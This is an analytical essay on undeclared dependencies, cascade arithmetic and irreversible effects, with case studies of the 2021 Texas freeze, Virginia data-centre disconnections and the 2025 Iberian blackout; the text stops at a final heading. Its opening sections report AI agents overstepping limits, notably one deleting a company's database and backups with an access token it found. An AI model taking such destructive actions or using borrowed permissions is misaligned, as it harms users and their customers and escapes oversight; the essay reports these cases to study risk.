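# Undeclared dependencies and irreversible cascades when AI agents act on infrastructure

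## Dependencies, cascades and irreversible effects: the terms and the argument

An AI agent with permission to delete a storage volume may delete a company's backups in the same call if the backups are stored inside the volume. This happened at the software firm PocketOS in 2026. People who run power grids, trading systems and data centres have always changed one part of a system without knowing everything that depends on it, and occasionally a small change has made many other parts fail. Now AI agents make such changes too. An AI agent is an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, whereas a chatbot only writes text for a person to read. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines agents in nearly the same way, and its examples of actions are running code, calling other programs and sending messages to other agents.

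### Dependencies, declared and undeclared

A dependency exists when one component needs another to work. A web shop needs its database and the database needs a disk, so the shop needs the disk too, even if the shop's programmers never thought about disks.

Coupling is broader than dependency. It is any path by which a change in one component changes another, whether or not the second needs the first. Two power lines that share a load are coupled. Neither needs the other in normal operation, but when one fails, its current shifts to the other and may overload it. Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues (2020), in *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks*, point out that this could be called a dependency after the fact, since the overloaded line stops working once its neighbour has failed. They still distinguish overloads from fixed dependencies, because with overloads the order of the failures changes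 the outcome.

A complete list of what a component needs can still miss a coupling. SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA*, the record of a 2017 workshop where engineers compared their own incidents, describes a server on which simple commands took minutes. A downstream log-processing program, which hardly anyone would have listed among the things the server needed, had stalled. A buffer had filled up behind it, and an auditing tool held each typed command while trying to write to the log.

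A dependency map is a record of components and the dependencies between them, which people have either declared or measured. An undeclared dependency is a dependency or other coupling missing from the records, models or permissions that the actor relies on, even if someone else knows of it. Bazel's *Dependencies*, a documentation page for a tool that builds programs from source files, gives an example. Package a uses b, and b uses c. Someone adds code to a that uses c directly and forgets to declare it. Everything still builds, because b brings in c. Later another engineer rewrites b to use d instead of c, and a breaks, although the change was consistent with every declared dependency. Bazel checks for missing declarations, but according to the same page the check cannot be complete in all cases, even though every component is a file the tool can open, which is not true of a power grid.

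Links go undeclared for different reasons. Sometimes nobody knows about them. *Critical Foundations*, a US commission's report on infrastructure, concluded that technical complexity could hide interdependencies until a major failure, according to *System and Sector Interdependencies*. Sometimes a colleague knows about the link but the actor does not. Surfing Complexity's *The demon of the gaps* (2026) describes how large software firms deliberately divide knowledge this way. Each engineer has to understand only one service and the interfaces of the services it calls. This lets many people work on one system, but it stops helping when a failure spreads from one service to another. Sometimes the link is documented but overlooked. Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data, had stated in its documentation where the backups were, but PocketOS's founder told readers he had not known, as ACS, the Australian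 Computer Society, reported.

The remedy depends on who knows about the link and whether it is written down. Only a test or an accident will reveal a link that nobody knows about. If a colleague knows about it, that knowledge has to reach whoever is about to act. If the link is already written down, the remedy is to check for it at the moment of action, because more mapping won't help.

### Cascades and their arithmetic

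A cascade is a sequence in which each failure causes further failures or makes them more likely. If a storm knocks down five power lines separately, those are common-cause failures, not a cascade. Idaho National Laboratory lists common-cause failures as a separate type, following a scheme that Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly published in 2001.

The simplest description of a cascade needs a single number, the propagation ratio r: the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes. One failure causes r more on average, those cause r² between them, and so on. If r is below 1, the average total, counting the first failure, is

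1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r).

*Self-organized model of cascade spreading* (2010) uses this formula for the average size of a cascade. The sum has no finite value when each failure causes one or more further failures on average. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) states that a cascade dies out when this average is below one and may go on indefinitely when it is above one.

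Suppose an operator's map contains every path by which failures spread except one, and that the mapped paths give r = 0.8. The operator expects an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 failures from each initial one. The omitted coupling adds 0.15 to r, so the true average is 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. In a system with r = 0.2, the same omission would have moved the average from 1.25 to about 1.54, which few people would notice. The effect of a missing link depends on how close r already was to 1, which an operator with an incomplete map will also misjudge.

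The error is also hard to see from experience. If the number of direct further failures follows a Poisson distribution (the usual choice when there are many small independent chances), the probability that a failure causes no others is e⁻ʳ, which is 45% at r = 0.8 and 39% at r = 0.95. Someone who watched ordinary faults for a few weeks could easily miss the difference. But the chance of a cascade of a hundred or more failures rises from about 0.14% to about 4%. Nearly all the extra damage comes from large cascades that the operator has probably never seen.

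The formula assumes that the consequences of each failure are independent of other failures, that r stays constant, and that the system never runs out of components. Real systems break all of these assumptions to some degree. *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data* (Dobson, Carrington and colleagues, 2017) reports a ratio of 0.28 across 14 years of a North American utility's records, but 0.13 in cascades without a weather cause and 0.55 in cascades with one. An average over the whole system can also mislead. In the simulations of *The mechanistic origin of branching-driven nucleation in abrupt phase transitions* (2026), a cascade in one confined area could start a general collapse while the system-wide ratio was still below 1. The formula is therefore better suited to judging how sensitive a system is to an omission than to forecasting. Valdez and colleagues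 give a similar warning about far more elaborate network models, which they believe show possible mechanisms but do not predict what a particular system will do.

### Grades of irreversibility

Calling an effect irreversible means little in practice unless one also says who would have to undo it, within what time and with what resources. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the actor must be able to write it back without anyone's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. The paper sorts agents' actions into five classes, from no effect to irreversible. A scale of three grades is enough for most of the cases that follow.

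In the mildest grade, the actor can undo the effect. For example, an agent that saved a copy of a file before editing it can restore the copy. But undoing is itself an action, and it can erase changes made in the meantime. When Waghmare and Sufi let a second person edit the file after the agent had, restoring the saved copy erased the later work in every trial. A more careful procedure, which merged the versions, kept the later edit if it was in another paragraph and made no change if both edits were on the same line.

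The next grade covers effects that only another party can undo. Railway recovered PocketOS's data after the founder had announced the loss of three months of bookings. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) counts an action as reversible only if the system running the agent can restore the earlier state by itself, so it would still class that deletion as irreversible. This seems right as a rule for when an agent should stop and ask, since an agent should not count on someone else to undo its actions. But it does not distinguish damage that a call to support can fix from permanent loss. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an action irreversible if no compensation for it exists or if compensation is prohibitively expensive.

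In the worst grade, the effect is permanent, either because no copy of the data survives or because people have already seen something, such as a message sent to a stranger, and restoring a backup can't undo that. An effect can also move from one grade to the next over time, as when a provider keeps deleted data for 48 hours and then destroys it.

Restoring a system's earlier state does not undo the harm done in the meantime. PocketOS got its data back, but the car-rental firms that relied on its software could not recover the time they lost in the outage, which Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* put at 30 hours. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing an undo by its consequences rather than by the command that performs it. It gives the example that reverting a file on one's own machine does not retract a release that customers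 have already received.

### The argument, premise by premise

With these terms, the case for worrying about agents on infrastructure looks like this:

1. Agents act on incomplete maps of what depends on what.
2. Some of the missing links can start a cascade or enlarge one.
3. Some of the resulting effects are permanent.
4. Agents add speed, volume and borrowed permissions, so that more such actions happen and people have less chance to stop them.

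It follows that a permitted action that looks local can do wide and lasting damage, and that this will happen more often as agents do more of the work. Some of the premises are better supported than others.

The claim that maps are incomplete needs the least evidence. SNAFUcatchers open with what they call Woods' theorem, that the accuracy of any single agent's model of a system falls rapidly as the system grows more complex. This is an unproven generalisation from watching operators at work, but few operators would dispute it, and it applies to people as much as to software. Agents' maps also have some gaps of their own. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) examined skills, the packages of reusable know-how that agents load for particular tasks, and found that they pull in further packages and services which the skill's own document may not mention. This does not show that agents' maps are worse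 than engineers' maps, because an agent can read a provider's entire documentation before it acts, which few engineers do. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, argues that agents often have a wrong model of the difference between a live system and a test system, or none at all. He works for Railway and was explaining an incident in which Railway's own interface had played a part, so he is well informed but has a stake in the explanation.

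One example is enough to show that a missing link can start a cascade. In another of the workshop's cases, engineers changed an installation recipe to build a single test server, believing that this could not affect anything else. An automatic process picked up the new recipe and began installing it on several hundred servers, where the new web server software failed to start. The monitoring tools needed the same software and failed with it. The site stayed up on a handful of machines whose automatic updates happened to be broken. The example doesn't show how often missing links start cascades. In the grid records of Dobson and colleagues, 84% of cascades ended with the initial outages, so the argument also needs evidence of how often a missing link makes a failure spread further.

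Some effects of agents' actions are permanent, but it is unclear how common they are. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls and had its model Claude classify them. About 8,000 (0.8%) appeared irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi reviewed 536 tools and labelled 115 of the 203 that change anything as irreversible, although those labels are drafts and a later review by one of the two matched them only about half the time. The two results are compatible if tools with irreversible effects are common but agents seldom call them. However, Claude judged each call in isolation, and a deletion that also destroys the backups looks like routine cleanup to anyone who does not know where the backups are. Undeclared dependencies would therefore make the 0.8% figure too low. Research on repair is also limited. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that 27 of 435 works offered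 any means of rolling back a bad decision, and fewer still could undo an effect on the outside world.

The premise about speed, volume and permissions covers most of what is specific to AI, and it needs the most evidence. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that an agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. A faulty script can do that too, but an agent chooses its own steps instead of repeating ones that somebody wrote. The evidence on volume and supervision is mixed. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent let it run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%, but the experienced users also interrupted it more often. About 73% of the sampled calls appeared to have some human involvement. The PocketOS agent borrowed permissions by using an access token it had found on the user's machine, which gave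 it access to the whole account.

Incentives may make this worse. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that the standard tests of agents reward them for going ahead without the information they need, and that if an assumption goes unchecked at one step, every later step relies on it. However, Anthropic found that its agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The premise requires a comparison between agents and engineers or scripts with the same permissions, and none of these figures provides one.

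### What one might bound

The blast radius of an action is the set of components it can damage, directly or through a cascade. A bound is a justified upper limit on damage, with its assumptions stated. It can apply to the probability, size or permanence of damage, and a measure that limits one of these may not limit the others. An access token limited to one project instead of a whole account makes a mistaken deletion outside that project less likely. Splitting a system into parts that share nothing limits how far a failure can spread. After the PocketOS incident, Railway changed its programming interface so that every deletion becomes final only after 48 hours. The delay doesn't reduce how often agents delete the wrong volume, and the outage may be just as wide, but the data survives if someone notices in time.

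People usually hope to support such limits with dependency maps and stress tests, which are simulated or live trials of how a system behaves under a chosen shock. Both can go wrong in the same way as the arithmetic above. An operator who works from r = 0.8 correctly calculates the chance of a hundred failures as about one in 700, but in the actual system it is about one in 24. Physical separation has the advantage of not depending on an estimate of r, but the claim that two parts share nothing is also a claim about couplings that someone must check.

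## Texas, February 2021: power cuts that shut off the gas supply to power stations

Most of Texas has its own power grid, almost separate from the rest of the country. In February 2021, its operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), could import at most 1,220 MW, less than 2% of the record winter demand it met that month. Gas-fired power stations made up 52% of the grid's generating capacity, and many of the wells and processing plants that supplied them ran on electricity from the same grid. During a severe cold spell that month, ERCOT ordered power cuts to keep the grid from collapsing, and some of those cuts stopped the production of gas that power stations needed.

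*The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) reports a joint inquiry by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for grids. A team of more than 50 specialists sent over 400 requests for data. FERC has no authority over gas production or processing, so those companies answered voluntarily, and the producers who answered accounted for only 22.3% of Texas gas output. The inquiry's figures for gas are therefore less certain than its figures for electricity.

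### From frozen equipment to missing fuel

A grid has to generate as much power as its customers use at every moment. If it generates less, the frequency of the current falls below its normal 60 Hz. If the frequency stays too low, generators disconnect to avoid damage. To prevent this, operators first use their reserves and disconnect customers who have agreed to it in advance. If that isn't enough, they temporarily disconnect customers who haven't agreed, which is called firm load shedding. These cuts are commonly called rolling blackouts because utilities try to move them from one area to the next.

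The cold first disabled generators. Across Texas and nearby states, 1,045 generating units had 4,124 outages, reductions in output or failures to start between 8 and 20 February. Freezing at the units caused 44.2% of these, and fuel problems, mostly with gas, caused another 31.4%. For more than two days, ERCOT had an average of 34,000 MW of generation unavailable, nearly half of its record winter demand.

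ERCOT then ordered load shedding, which reached 20,000 MW on 15 February and lasted nearly three days. The inquiry's often-quoted total of 23,418 MW also includes two neighbouring grid operators, which shed up to 2,718 MW and 700 MW respectively, for a few hours each. Their cuts were smaller and shorter because they could import power from farther east, nearly 13,000 MW at the peak.

ERCOT decides how much load to shed, and local utilities choose which circuits to cut, leaving out those that serve critical loads such as hospitals and police stations. According to FERC and NERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations*, the preliminary findings of their inquiry, most of the gas production and processing facilities surveyed were not listed as critical or otherwise protected, so utilities cut power to some of them. Gas output fell further, leaving gas-fired stations with less fuel just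 when ERCOT needed them to reconnect people. Pipelines mostly kept running because most had backup power, according to the same findings.

### A documented link that was missing from the lists

This dependency was undeclared, although many people knew about it. After a cold spell in February 2011, FERC and NERC investigated and named load shedding as one of the main causes of that year's gas shortfall, along with frozen wells and icy roads. They also described how the two industries were coming to rely on each other more, as cheap shale gas made gas a more popular fuel for power stations and gas companies increasingly used compressors that ran on electricity instead of gas. Yet ten years later ERCOT did not anticipate that load shedding would reduce the gas supply to power stations. FERC and NERC attribute this to the fact that ERCOT doesn't carry out the disconnections itself.

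The utilities relied on gas companies to apply for protection from power cuts, but the application form excluded "field services", a category that usually includes gas producers. The Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates oil and gas, said this might be one reason producers had not applied, and it reworded the form in March 2021. At least one producer had enrolled some of its sites in an ERCOT programme for customers willing to be disconnected when power is short, so ERCOT was counting those sites among the loads it could safely switch off.

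A utility employee choosing which circuits to cut at two in the morning could hardly have worked out which ones supplied gas plants. Someone had to add that information to the list beforehand, and this had not happened despite the 2011 report.

### How much the loop added

Nobody knows how much of the gas shortfall the load shedding caused. FERC and NERC could not tell which gas facilities had lost power to load shedding and which to the weather, because both were happening at once and many of the facilities had never been identified as critical. That missing information had also allowed the power cuts and the gas shortage to worsen each other.

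The inquiry attributed 58% of the fall in gas production directly to cold weather. This includes production lost when companies shut down wells to protect them and when trucks could not reach sites on icy roads. It attributed 23.5% to loss of power, or 21.5% in another passage of the same report. That figure covers both load shedding and power lines that failed in the storm, so load shedding directly caused no more than that share, at least among the companies that answered.

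The timing also suggests that the loop made an existing shortage worse. Of the gas-fired units that had trouble getting fuel, 60% had suffered outages or reductions by 14 February, before any load shedding. Most of the decline in gas supply in Oklahoma and in northern and western Texas had also happened by then. But in central, eastern and southern Texas, most of the decline came on or after 15 February, so load shedding may have mattered more there.

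Gas supply problems caused 27.3% of all the generating outages. If loss of power caused 23.5% of those, it caused about 6% of the total. In a cascade of average size 1/(1 − r), where r is the propagation ratio, the share of failures caused by earlier ones is r. This rough calculation therefore puts the propagation ratio for one full turn of the loop at about 0.06, far too low to keep a cascade going.

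The true ratio during the load shedding may have been higher. The calculation averages over 13 days, though there was no load shedding in the first week, and it assumes that gas shortages disable power stations in proportion to the missing gas. It also counts a small reduction in output the same as the loss of a whole station. On the other hand, it attributes every power failure at a gas facility to load shedding, including those caused by ice. The cold would probably have caused a severe shortage even without the loop, but 6% of 34,000 MW is about 2,000 MW, more than ERCOT could import from all its neighbours combined.

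### How close the grid came to collapse

ERCOT still had reason to disconnect customers. It ordered the first 1,000 MW of cuts at 1:20 a.m. on 15 February and another 1,000 MW at 1:45, but generation was falling faster than these cuts reduced demand. Five generators producing a total of 1,712 MW failed or ran down to zero within five minutes. ERCOT ordered a further 3,000 MW of cuts at 1:50, and a minute later the grid's frequency fell below 59.4 Hz.

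Texas rules let generators disconnect automatically if the frequency stays below 59.4 Hz for more than nine minutes. About 17,000 MW of generation would have done so, which could have blacked out the entire ERCOT grid. ERCOT ordered a further 3,500 MW of cuts at 1:55 a.m., and the frequency rose back above 59.4 Hz after four minutes and 23 seconds below it. By 2 a.m. ERCOT had ordered 10,500 MW of cuts in 40 minutes.

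As a further defence, relays automatically disconnect 5% of the load if the frequency falls to 59.3 Hz. The lowest recorded frequency was 59.304 Hz, and a few of the relays had already acted. However, FERC and NERC warn that such a sudden disconnection might have pushed the frequency or the voltage too high and caused more generators to fail. In their view, only a detailed simulation could show how far the blackout would then have spread.

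In its preliminary findings, the inquiry judged the decision to shed load correct, and that seems right. With a better list of critical facilities, grid operators would still have had to cut off some customers in those minutes, though not the same ones.

### What came back and what did not

Late on 17 February, ERCOT told the utilities to reconnect the last of the customers they had cut off, and it resumed normal operations on the 19th. Some people waited longer for power because of ice damage. Gas production had returned to its earlier level by the end of the month.

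More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. Utilities struggled to rotate the cuts because they had few circuits left to use. They had to reserve at least 25% of the load for the automatic relays, and they could not cut critical circuits. Eventually they also cut some of the reserved circuits, which weakened the automatic protection.

FERC and NERC cite a July 2021 press report that at least 210 people died, and connect most of the deaths to the power outages. People died of hypothermia, carbon monoxide poisoning and medical conditions made worse by the cold. The Texas health department later put the toll at 246, and BuzzFeed News estimated from excess deaths that it was closer to 700. No one can say how many of these deaths the loop added. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the cost to the Texas economy at $80 billion to $130 billion.

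Disconnecting a circuit is one of the most reversible actions on a grid, since the utility can normally reconnect it without outside help. The consequences were permanent because the cuts lasted for days in freezing weather. Anyone who classified the command by how easily it could be undone would have called it safe.

### The Texas map

Texas responded with Senate Bill 3, a law that took effect on 8 June 2021. It created a committee to map the state's electricity supply chain, including the gas facilities, and update the map every year. The committee's members are the heads of the Public Utility Commission, the Railroad Commission and ERCOT. The law also required the two commissions to write rules for designating gas facilities as critical. Only a facility that is prepared to operate in a weather emergency can qualify. Keeping the power on does little good if a well has frozen. Facilities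 on the map that directly supply gas-fired power stations must prepare for extreme weather and accept inspections.

This addresses the right problem, since it no longer relies on each gas company to fill in the right form. But even a perfect map could have prevented only the part of the 2021 gas shortfall caused by load shedding, which was less than a quarter in the inquiry's sample. The law's requirements for winter preparation probably matter more, because a map alone doesn't prevent freezing.

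The state can also usefully protect only a limited number of facilities. Utilities cut power by the circuit, so protecting one gas plant keeps its neighbours connected too, and customers elsewhere lose power instead. In February 2021 ERCOT had to shed between 14% and 28% of its peak load, and utilities were already running out of circuits to cut. If the map marked every well as critical, they would have too few left. The committee therefore has to know which facilities power stations depend on, which is harder than finding out which facilities exist. The same difficulty arises in estimating an AI agent's blast radius from a map. FERC and NERC listed the criteria for critical gas facilities among the questions that needed further study.

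### Later winters

The Texas grid has done better in later cold spells. FERC and NERC's *January 2025 Arctic Events* (2025) reviews storms in which no operator in Texas or the eastern United States had to shed load. Unplanned outages in Texas peaked at 13,990 MW, compared with 34,290 MW in 2021. A storm in December 2022 led to 5,400 MW of load shedding, but on the eastern grid.

One explanation is that generators were better prepared than in 2021. That year, 81% of the freeze-related outages occurred at temperatures that the unit's owner said it could withstand. About 82% of the companies that had declared to ERCOT that they were ready for winter had at least one unit freeze. In October 2021 the state adopted a rule requiring specific measures, such as windbreaks and monthly tests of freeze protection. Freezing accounted for 18% of the outages in January 2025, compared with 44% in 2021, but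 the 2025 figure covers a much larger area, and fewer than half of the outages had a reported cause. By then ERCOT also had batteries, which supplied 3,800 MW at peak times, about three times the 2021 import limit.

The other explanation is that the later storms were milder. According to FERC and NERC, Texas weather stations recorded an average of 6.4 consecutive freezing days in February 2021, 2.2 in December 2022, 2.6 in January 2024 and 1.7 in the worst of the January 2025 storms. The temperature fell much faster in December 2022 than in 2021, by 28°F in 12 hours compared with 16°F, but a long freeze is probably worse for the gas supply than a sudden one. Gas wells also produce water, and they shut down if their tanks fill up because trucks can't get through to empty them.

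Both explanations are probably partly right, but these figures cannot show how much each contributed. Measuring that would require comparing outage rates at the same temperatures and after the same number of freezing days, and as of January 2025, Texas had not had another freeze as long as the one in 2021.

The better results also provide very little evidence about whether the map is accurate, because the loop can start only when utilities cut customers off in cold weather, and in January 2025 they did not have to. The 2021 law provides for at least one load-shedding drill every summer and every winter. A drill can show whether utilities follow their lists, but a drill in which nobody loses power will not reveal that a gas plant is missing from a list.

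## Virginia 2024 and Iberia 2025: automatic protection that grid operators had not modelled

In Texas, people decided which circuits to cut, but in Virginia in July 2024 and in Spain in April 2025, equipment disconnected automatically, following settings that the grid operators did not fully know. The grid in Virginia lost about 1,500 MW of demand, with no serious consequences. In Spain and Portugal, the entire grid went down in about a minute and a half.

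### Voltage and the equipment that reacts to it

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a wire. Operators keep it near a nominal value, such as 400 kV on Spain's largest lines, because too little makes equipment malfunction and too much damages it. Frequency is nearly the same across a whole grid, but voltage differs from place to place, so operators have to control it locally.

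They do this mainly through reactive power. Reactive power measures the energy in an alternating-current grid that moves back and forth between the generators and the coils and capacitors in connected equipment without doing useful work. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that, by convention, coils consume reactive power, which lowers the voltage, and capacitors produce it, which raises the voltage. A power line does both. The amount it produces depends on its voltage, which hardly changes, but the amount it consumes is proportional to the square of the current, so if the current halves, consumption falls to a quarter. A lightly loaded line therefore raises the voltage. This can happen when customers disconnect or a distant power station disconnects, because less current then flows along the line.

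Protective relays measure voltage or frequency and disconnect a machine, a solar farm or a building when the reading stays outside a set range for longer than a set delay. Owners choose these settings to protect their own equipment, but each setting also creates a coupling with the rest of the grid, because voltage determines which equipment stays connected and that equipment in turn affects the voltage. The coupling is undeclared if the grid operator's model omits the setting.

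### Three dips within a minute

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line in Virginia and caused a short circuit. A line like this reconnects automatically after a fault, in case the fault was temporary. This line made three attempts at each end, which caused new faults because the original one was permanent. NERC's *Incident Review* reports six faults in 82 seconds. The line's protection cleared each one correctly within 66 milliseconds, but the local voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal during the faults.

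The area had many data centres. Their uninterruptible power supplies switch the computers to batteries as soon as the voltage dips, and most designs switch back soon after it recovers. Some of the data centres also had equipment that counts dips. Typically, if it detects three within one minute, it moves the building to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. The third dip came about 16 seconds after the first. At that moment about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid and did not return for hours. Another common design, a flywheel that starts a diesel engine, usually needs manual reconnection after a single dip.

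With one reconnection attempt instead of three, the line would have produced only two dips, too few to trigger a rule that requires three.

The sudden loss of demand raised the frequency to 60.047 Hz and the voltage to 7% above normal. Operators brought the voltage down by switching off capacitors. NERC was more worried about future events, because planners had prepared for sudden losses of generation but not for losses of demand on this scale. Under the N-1 rule, a grid must survive the failure of any single component, but planners can apply the rule properly only if they know that a fault on one line will also disconnect 1,500 MW of customers.

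### Why the grid models lacked the rule

The utility knew how often its line would try to reconnect, and the data centres knew their counting rule. Anyone who knew both could have predicted the result with simple arithmetic, but nobody had put them together. Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, argues in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that no individual setting was wrong. Moving to batteries costs a data centre almost nothing, while losing a rack of computers is expensive, so engineers chose cautious settings. They then copied their designs from site to site, which made the sites react together. He also wants utilities to publish their reconnection sequences, because data centres can't coordinate with a sequence they haven't seen.

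Records of ordinary faults would not have revealed the rule either. A building with batteries normally returns to the grid almost at once after one or two voltage dips, so a model based on those records would have predicted an equally quick return after a third.

NERC had little power to demand the settings because it did not regulate data centres. Its review, published in January 2025, recommended that utilities require models of how large customers respond to disturbances. It then sent utilities and grid operators an alert with recommended practices, and their answers showed that they generally lacked adequate procedures for these customers. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), a stronger alert dated 4 May 2026, lists seven "essential actions". Among other things, planners should collect the settings of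 power supplies and protective devices, including when a site will reconnect. Transmission owners should install fault recorders and, where possible, test new sites at voltages 10% above and below normal. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says companies must implement these actions, but the alert itself only required them to report their progress by 3 August, and they face no penalty for not taking the actions.

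On 16 July 2026 FERC ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards for computing loads by 31 December. According to PJM, the grid operator for the region that includes Virginia, this first set will not specify which disturbances a data centre must ride through (stay connected during). PJM expects those requirements in 2027. Texas's own ride-through rules took effect on 1 August 2026.

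Six days after FERC's order, data centres in Virginia disconnected again, on a larger scale. A line failed at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July, and data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. This raised the voltage, which caused a second group, drawing 1,099 MW, to disconnect as well. PJM's total demand fell by about 3,800 MW, somewhat less than the two groups' combined load. PJM's preliminary account describes a single fault, so abolishing the counting rule would probably not have prevented this event.

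The second wave makes this a cascade. For each megawatt lost in the first wave, about 0.37 megawatts were lost in the second, which is roughly equivalent to the propagation ratio. In 2024 NERC reported no second wave after a loss half as large. The ratio may therefore rise with the size of the initial loss, which would make small events a poor guide to large ones.

Until the settings are available, planners can assume the worst. Savalia describes guidance from ERCOT to model sites whose settings are in doubt as disconnecting if the voltage stays below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds, and as not reconnecting during the simulation. An owner who can demonstrate better performance gets a more favourable model. This seems a good way to treat an unknown coupling, since it protects the grid in the meantime and gives the owner a reason to share the information.

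### Spain: curing the oscillations

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 cut power to more than 50 million people. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Specialists from two operators that the blackout had not affected led the panel, which published its final report in March 2026.

The day was mild and sunny. Wind and solar plants supplied about 70% of Spain's generation, and the country was exporting about 5,000 MW. Only ten conventional power stations were controlling the voltage, and few of them were in the south-west, where most of the wind and solar plants were.

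Shortly after noon, voltage, frequency and power flows swung back and forth in two episodes. In the first, from 12:03 to 12:08, they swung about once every 1.6 seconds (0.63 Hz). The panel traced this to converters in southern Spain, the electronics that connect solar and wind plants to the grid. In the second, from 12:19 to 12:22, generators in Iberia swung against those in eastern Europe about once every five seconds, a pattern that European operators already knew.

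The Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica, and its French counterpart followed their agreed protocol for such cases. They reduced exports to France, and Red Eléctrica reconnected ten transmission lines to strengthen the grid. Both measures reduced the current on each line, which raised the voltage. Red Eléctrica also disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that lower the voltage, because the voltage had dropped too far during the oscillations.

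The measures almost certainly raised the voltage. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the panel's briefing for journalists, describes the rise as a natural consequence, though still within the permitted range. It is less clear how much this contributed to the collapse. Bialek, a power engineer at Imperial College London, attributes the first disconnections to the measures. The panel concluded that the oscillations did not directly cause the blackout, but that the response to them helped create the conditions for it. The timing fits the panel's version better, because the final voltage rise began as large plants reduced their output, ten minutes after the second episode ended.

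The panel judged that the measures had damped the oscillations. EPRI, a US research institute, was more sceptical in its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). It estimated from measurements during the oscillations that damping was close to zero, and asked why nobody had started hydroelectric plants, which could have damped the oscillations and helped control the voltage. The review was paid for by two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, which had an interest in seeing the grid operator criticised.

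EPRI also counted more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning. In one ten-minute period, operators disconnected 17 reactors, connected five lines and twice changed the voltage setting of a direct-current link. The software that checks a grid for hidden risks usually runs every five to fifteen minutes, so operators who switch this fast may be relying on an analysis that predates their latest changes. EPRI could not find out what software the Spanish control room had or what it showed.

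This is the grid case closest to an AI agent making a sensible repair that damages something it isn't watching. The operators applied an agreed procedure that stopped the oscillations but moved the voltage closer to its limit. The parallel isn't exact, because the operators were watching the voltage on the main lines and had kept it within the rules. But many solar and wind plants connect through collector substations, and *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) points out that transmission operators could not observe the excessive voltage there. They also could not rely on plants to stay connected up to the official limit. An agent that monitored more variables would have the same difficulty if nobody had told it the real limits.

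### From 12:32 to the blackout

At 12:32 the voltage on the main lines was below 420 kV and the oscillations had subsided. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* and Bialek both give the panel's reconstruction of what followed:

| Time | Event | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large wind and solar plants reduce their output | about 500 MW |
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Smaller wind and solar units drop out for unknown reasons | 208 MW |
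| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Net demand on local grids rises, partly because rooftop solar drops out | about 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects several plants | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
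| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects | |

The first 500 MW mattered because Spain required renewable plants to operate at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. When they produced less, they absorbed less, and the voltage rose. When a plant disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power altogether and left the lines more lightly loaded, which pushed the voltage higher and disconnected more plants.

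Spain's limits left almost no margin between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage at which generators could disconnect. Most of Europe keeps its main lines between 380 and 420 kV, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV at times and required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some plants were set to disconnect below the required level, and some disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief peak to pass. Bialek notes that plants were disconnecting while the voltage on Spain's main lines was still below 435 kV.

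Operators still had unconnected reactors that could have lowered the voltage. About 58% of the country's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, but staff had to switch the rest on manually and didn't have time. In France, about half the reactors can connect automatically.

Grid operators had little visibility of the smallest solar systems, those under 1 MW. Data from two inverter manufacturers showed that rooftop systems disconnected as the voltage on the main grid rose. Their owners then drew more power from the grid. The panel found that this extra demand raised the voltage rather than lowering it, because it reduced the load on some transmission lines. The load presumably fell because more of the power from the south-west was used nearby instead of travelling long distances. Nobody knows exactly how much rooftop solar disconnected, since the estimate of 317 MW also includes an increase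 in consumption caused by the higher voltage.

Spain's automatic load shedding worked as designed and made the voltage problem worse. Disconnecting customers was the right response to falling frequency in Texas, but in Spain it further reduced the load on the lines and removed equipment that absorbed reactive power. The investigation found that blocking the load shedding would not have prevented the blackout.

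Operators fully restored Portugal's grid at 12:22 a.m. the next day and Spain's transmission grid at about 4 a.m. Several attempts to restart Spanish regions from their own power stations failed, so operators had to supply those regions from neighbouring areas. France and Morocco also provided power for the restart. Voice communication failures at local grid companies and power stations slowed the restoration.

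### Who was responsible

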